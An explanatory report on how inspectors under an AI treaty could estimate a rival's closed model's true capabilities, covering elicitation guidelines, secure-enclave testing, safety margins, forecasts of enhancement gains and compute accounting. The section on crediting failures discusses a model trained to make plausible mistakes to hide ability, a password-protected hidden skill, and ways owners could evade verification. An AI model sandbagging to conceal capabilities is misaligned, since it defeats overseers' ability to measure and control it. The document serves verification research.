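Access to internal evidence can lead outsiders to a different conclusion from the owner's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. A rival state's inspectors would need similar records to make such a judgement, and an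 owner whose model was close to a treaty limit would have a strong reason to withhold them.

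## How can an inspector reduce the inequality or allow for it?

An inspector can try to elicit more of the model's capabilities, or estimate what its test missed and allow for that. The two states can also agree to limit something easier to measure. No state has yet used any of these remedies on a rival's closed model. The table shows which remedies come from published proposals and which are inferences from related work.

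| Remedy | Shortage it addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting failures that are easy to fix | Time and scaffolds | METR's guidelines for company models |
| Testing the owner's finished system | Scaffolds and past post-training | Inference from proposals for checking that a tested model is the one in use |
| Using the owner's data in a guarded facility | Data and scaffolds | Proposed for tests; extending it to training is an inference |
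| Watching the owner's staff elicit | All five resources | Proposed as a safeguard against false reports |
| Measuring the shortfall at home | None, but estimates its effect | Inference |
| Adding a safety margin | None, but allows for its effect | Company practice; applying it to a stronger owner is an inference |
| Limiting training compute | Makes elicitation unnecessary | Most draft agreements |

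### Crediting failures that are easy to fix

In 2024, METR published guidelines for testers who can't try every improvement themselves. The testers do some basic elicitation, look at why the model still fails, and treat each failure according to how easily more work would fix it. They improve the model on one set of tasks, the development set, and keep a separate set for the final test.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
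|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the fault and rerun, correct it by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix the main cases on the development set and leave the rest |

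A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small change would remove it on almost any task. An attentive person can usually recognise one without knowing the subject. A trade-off is also easy to fix, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. For example, a model trained to check its work less may make more mistakes on other tasks.

Suppose inspectors get the model to break into 35 of the 100 practice networks and read the records of the 65 failures. They judge 9 to be spurious, 12 to be trade-offs and 44 to be real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the result to 44. Counting the trade-offs too, as METR allows, raises it to 56, over the treaty's limit of 50. The two states would therefore have to agree before the first test on how to treat trade-offs. The owner could also object that the model never broke into the networks added to its score, so inspectors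 should fix the fault and rerun the attempt whenever the verdict depends on it.

METR proposes checks on the testers as well. A third party can read the records and confirm that the testers followed the rules for each failure. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to beat their score. METR doesn't expect the first team to rule out every improvement, because a second team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works within a week. In an inspection, the second team would be more useful if it came from another state or laboratory, because a team with the same background and tools as the first would probably miss the same things.

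This method saves engineering time and partly makes up for a poor scaffold, but it does little about missing data and experts. METR counts a lack of domain knowledge as a real failure and leaves it in the result, but an owner with secret intrusion methods could fix it by training the model on them. An owner could also train the model to make plausible technical mistakes instead of refusing. METR suggests testing whether the procedure would catch hidden ability by running it on a model with a password-protected skill. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

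### Borrowing the owner's systems, data and staff

Inspectors could ask to test the complete system the owner uses, such as an agent built for network intrusion. They would then benefit from the owner's scaffold and past post-training without having to reproduce either. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could confirm that the system they test is the one in use. A secure chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if the weights or software change, and signs it. The inspectors compare the hash from the test with the hash from the data centre where the model normally runs. The owner could defeat this check by building its intrusion system after the inspectors leave, or by running it somewhere they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies might notice a far more capable model from its economic or military effects, but they warn that its use in cyber operations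 may be hard to detect.

Sharing data requires a place where neither side can read the other's secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a pilot in which outside organisations tested a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that Google couldn't see. One set of questions came from MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, and another from Singapore's AI safety institute. The earlier pilot with AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data. The Google test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. Each side checks a signed hash of the enclave's software and approves the code that will run. The owner then sends in the weights, and the testers send in their questions. The testers receive overall scores, and the enclave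 shuts down.

The Google pilot tested a small model on fixed questions, and elicitation requires far more than that. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could perhaps support fine-tuning and other open-ended work, but specifying which code may run and what the evaluators may see would be complicated. They suggest that the two sides might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to experiment on the model. Baker and colleagues point out that an owner can limit leaks by releasing only a pass or a fail. But inspectors who see only that result can't sort failures by METR's method, so the bot would have to sort them inside the enclave.

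If both sides could train a model in an enclave, they might also be able to pool their secret data. The owner would supply its intrusion records, and the inspectors would supply their secret methods. A program approved by both would train the model on all of this, test it and report the number of networks. It would then erase the trained copy so that the owner could not question it about the inspectors' methods.

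Both sides would still have to trust the hardware. Google owned the model in the pilot and also ran the cloud service, so the testers relied on the chip makers not to help Google read their questions. A rival state would have much less reason to trust chips made in the owner's country. The owner could also supply useless records, and the inspectors wouldn't be able to read them to check. They could instead compare results with and without the secret records, and would have reason to be suspicious if those records helped less than public ones.

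The owner's staff could also do the elicitation while inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart suggest this for cases where the chips aren't secure enough to protect a test. It could make use of all five of the owner's resources, but the staff would be helping to show that their own state had broken a treaty, so their incentive to do the work badly is strongest when the model is over the limit. They could choose a weak method, stop early or leave out the best data, and a deliberate failure can look just like a lack of ability in the model.

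An owner whose model is within the limit will make a good effort only if it gains from it. Suppose the inspectors reach 35 networks alone and must allow for another 20, making 55, so they can't clear the model. If the owner's staff then work skilfully in front of them and reach 42, the inspectors might reduce the allowance to 5 and clear the model at 47. This rewards a compliant owner for good work, but an owner whose model could reach 60 would get the same reward by stopping at 42.

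The inspectors therefore need evidence of effort that doesn't depend on the score. They could first ask the staff to improve an older model whose best performance the inspectors already know. They could also require a full account of the methods used, so that outside specialists could see which known methods the staff had left out. Riegler and colleagues propose something similar for companies, which would publish each result as a lower bound along with the test conditions. Inspectors could also interview staff separately, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective for verification in general. These checks might expose crude sabotage, but they would probably miss a method known only to a few people who kept quiet.

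### Measuring the shortfall at home

A state with its own frontier models can measure how much an inspection typically misses. METR already advises testers to try their procedure on a reference model. A state could go further by giving one of its models to a team that had never worked on it, with the access, compute and number of days that the treaty allows. A second team would then do the best it could with the laboratory's full resources. If the first team got the model into 33 networks and the second into 47, the state could use the shortfall of 14 as an estimate of D, the most that the owner could add to the inspectors' result.

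One trial isn't enough, because models differ. Suppose trials on five models give shortfalls of 6, 9, 11, 14 and 22 networks, and the inspectors get the owner's model into 35. Adding the middle value gives 46, which is within the limit, while adding the largest gives 57. If the owner's model were a random sixth case, the chance that its shortfall would exceed all five would be one in six. For n trials the chance is

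1/(n + 1),

so the state would need 19 trials to reduce it to 5%. Few states could afford 19 full-scale efforts on frontier models. Smaller models would be cheaper but might behave differently.

The inspector also cannot treat the owner's model as a random case. The owner's engineers may have better methods than the inspector's laboratories, in which case "full effort" in the inspector's own trials falls short of what the owner can do. The owner may have trained its model together with a private scaffold. A state without frontier laboratories, or an international agency, could run trials on open-weight models and compare its results with those of the developers' own versions. It would then have to assume that the shortfall was similar for a larger, closed model.

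### Adding a safety margin

Inspectors can add an estimate of what they missed to their result as a safety margin. Suppose a model would need ten times the training compute to reach the limit in their tests. If the owner's remaining gain is equivalent to 5 times the compute, the model stays below the limit by a factor of 2. If the gain is 20 times, the model exceeds the limit by a factor of 2. If the limit is 50 networks and each tenfold increase in compute adds 20, the inspectors' result is 30, and the owner would reach 44 with a gain of 5 and 56 with a gain of 20.

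Both gains are within the range that Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques, though inspectors will already have used some of what is publicly known.

Company practice gives little guidance on how large the margin should be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that a model can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is sufficient. It considers a rule that elicitation should exceed the likely attacker's effort, but an inspector with fewer resources can't follow that rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one company scored 25% for how it allows for later improvements. Its policy referred to a "safety buffer", and the reviewers wanted to know which enhancements and forecasts it was based on.

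A treaty could treat a result inside the margin as a reason to look more closely, to avoid accusing owners who had complied. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and then temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. If the inspectors allowed for a gain of 20, or 26 networks, any result above 24 would trigger the first step. An owner could still avoid attention by saving its best post-training until after the inspection.

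### How soon does a result expire?

The owner's remaining gain can grow after the inspectors leave, as its engineers invent or learn new techniques. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried in March 2024 to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They collected techniques published from 2020 to 2023, guessed what each would be worth on an average task, and grouped them into five categories. Because the categories overlap, they didn't simply multiply the gains. They ranked them from C_0, the largest, to C_4, and calculated

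total gain = C_0 × C_1^M × C_2^(M²) × C_3^(M³) × C_4^(M⁴),

with M set at 0.6. Two categories worth 100 and 10 would together be worth about 400 instead of 1,000. By this method, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. When they varied M from 0.3 to 0.8, it grew between fourfold and fortyfold.

These rates show how quickly an inspection result could go out of date. Suppose the inspectors' result is a factor F below the limit, the owner's remaining gain on that day is G, and new techniques multiply this gain by h each year. The owner could then bring the model up to the limit after

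12 × log(F/G)/log(h) months.

The table gives the answer in months when F is 10.

| Owner's remaining gain at the inspection | Fourfold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year | Fortyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously, because many of their inputs are guesses. Researchers spent more compute on enhancements over time, which makes the techniques seem to have improved faster than they did. The list also omits some techniques, which makes progress look slower. For a single model, Lifland and colleagues expect diminishing returns and perhaps a ceiling. They doubt, for example, that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. An owner's model that already includes most known techniques might therefore improve more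 slowly than the table suggests. But even the slowest rate would use up a gap of 10 in under two years, so a treaty should give each result an expiry date.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and research, and retest models when new techniques appear. Inspectors could do the same if the treaty let them return, but they would also need regular visits to allow for techniques the owner kept secret.

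### Limiting training compute instead

States could avoid the problem of elicitation by limiting the number of computing operations used to train a model. Inspectors could check this number without being skilled at improving the model, although they would need expertise in hardware and access to the owner's data centres.

Inspectors can check the limit with compute accounting. The owner declares what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to check it, then add up the time accounted for. Suppose a cluster provides 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, the owner accounts for 9.2 million, and a forbidden training run would take 2 million. The missing 0.8 million would be too little for that run. But the accounts can be misleading. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an owner might declare 10^25 operations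 when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring can already detect large clusters, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. No published study gives its rate of false alarms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a stricter method for a cluster's operator to prove that it ran nothing undeclared. An owner could get around this with a hidden cluster, which the method isn't designed to find. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

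The main disadvantage of a limit on training compute is that compute is only a rough guide to capability. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 operations, and the owner uses 9 × 10^24. Fine-tuning that uses another 1% of that compute keeps the total under the limit. If the fine-tuning improves the model as much as five times the training compute would, the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Better scaffolds and more inference compute wouldn't count towards the limit. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that uses extra inference compute to make a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. The limit could also forbid a large model that posed no danger.

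The limit also weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a permitted run can achieve after two years what once took nine times as much compute. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that for developers catching up with the frontier, the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year once post-training is included. At those rates, a permitted run could achieve after two years what once took 256 to 3,600 times as much compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could prevent violations indefinitely with a fixed limit. They suggest verification could instead let states understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

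A limit on total compute might also slow progress in post-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also drives improvements in algorithms. They derive that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Their model does not allow for AI systems that keep accelerating research without more compute. The result also wouldn't apply to a limit on single training runs, since the owner could use the compute it saved for post-training experiments.

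An agreement could combine a compute limit with capability tests. Compute accounting would show which models came close to the limit, and inspectors would spend their limited time testing those. They would still have to estimate how much more capability the owner could elicit from each one.
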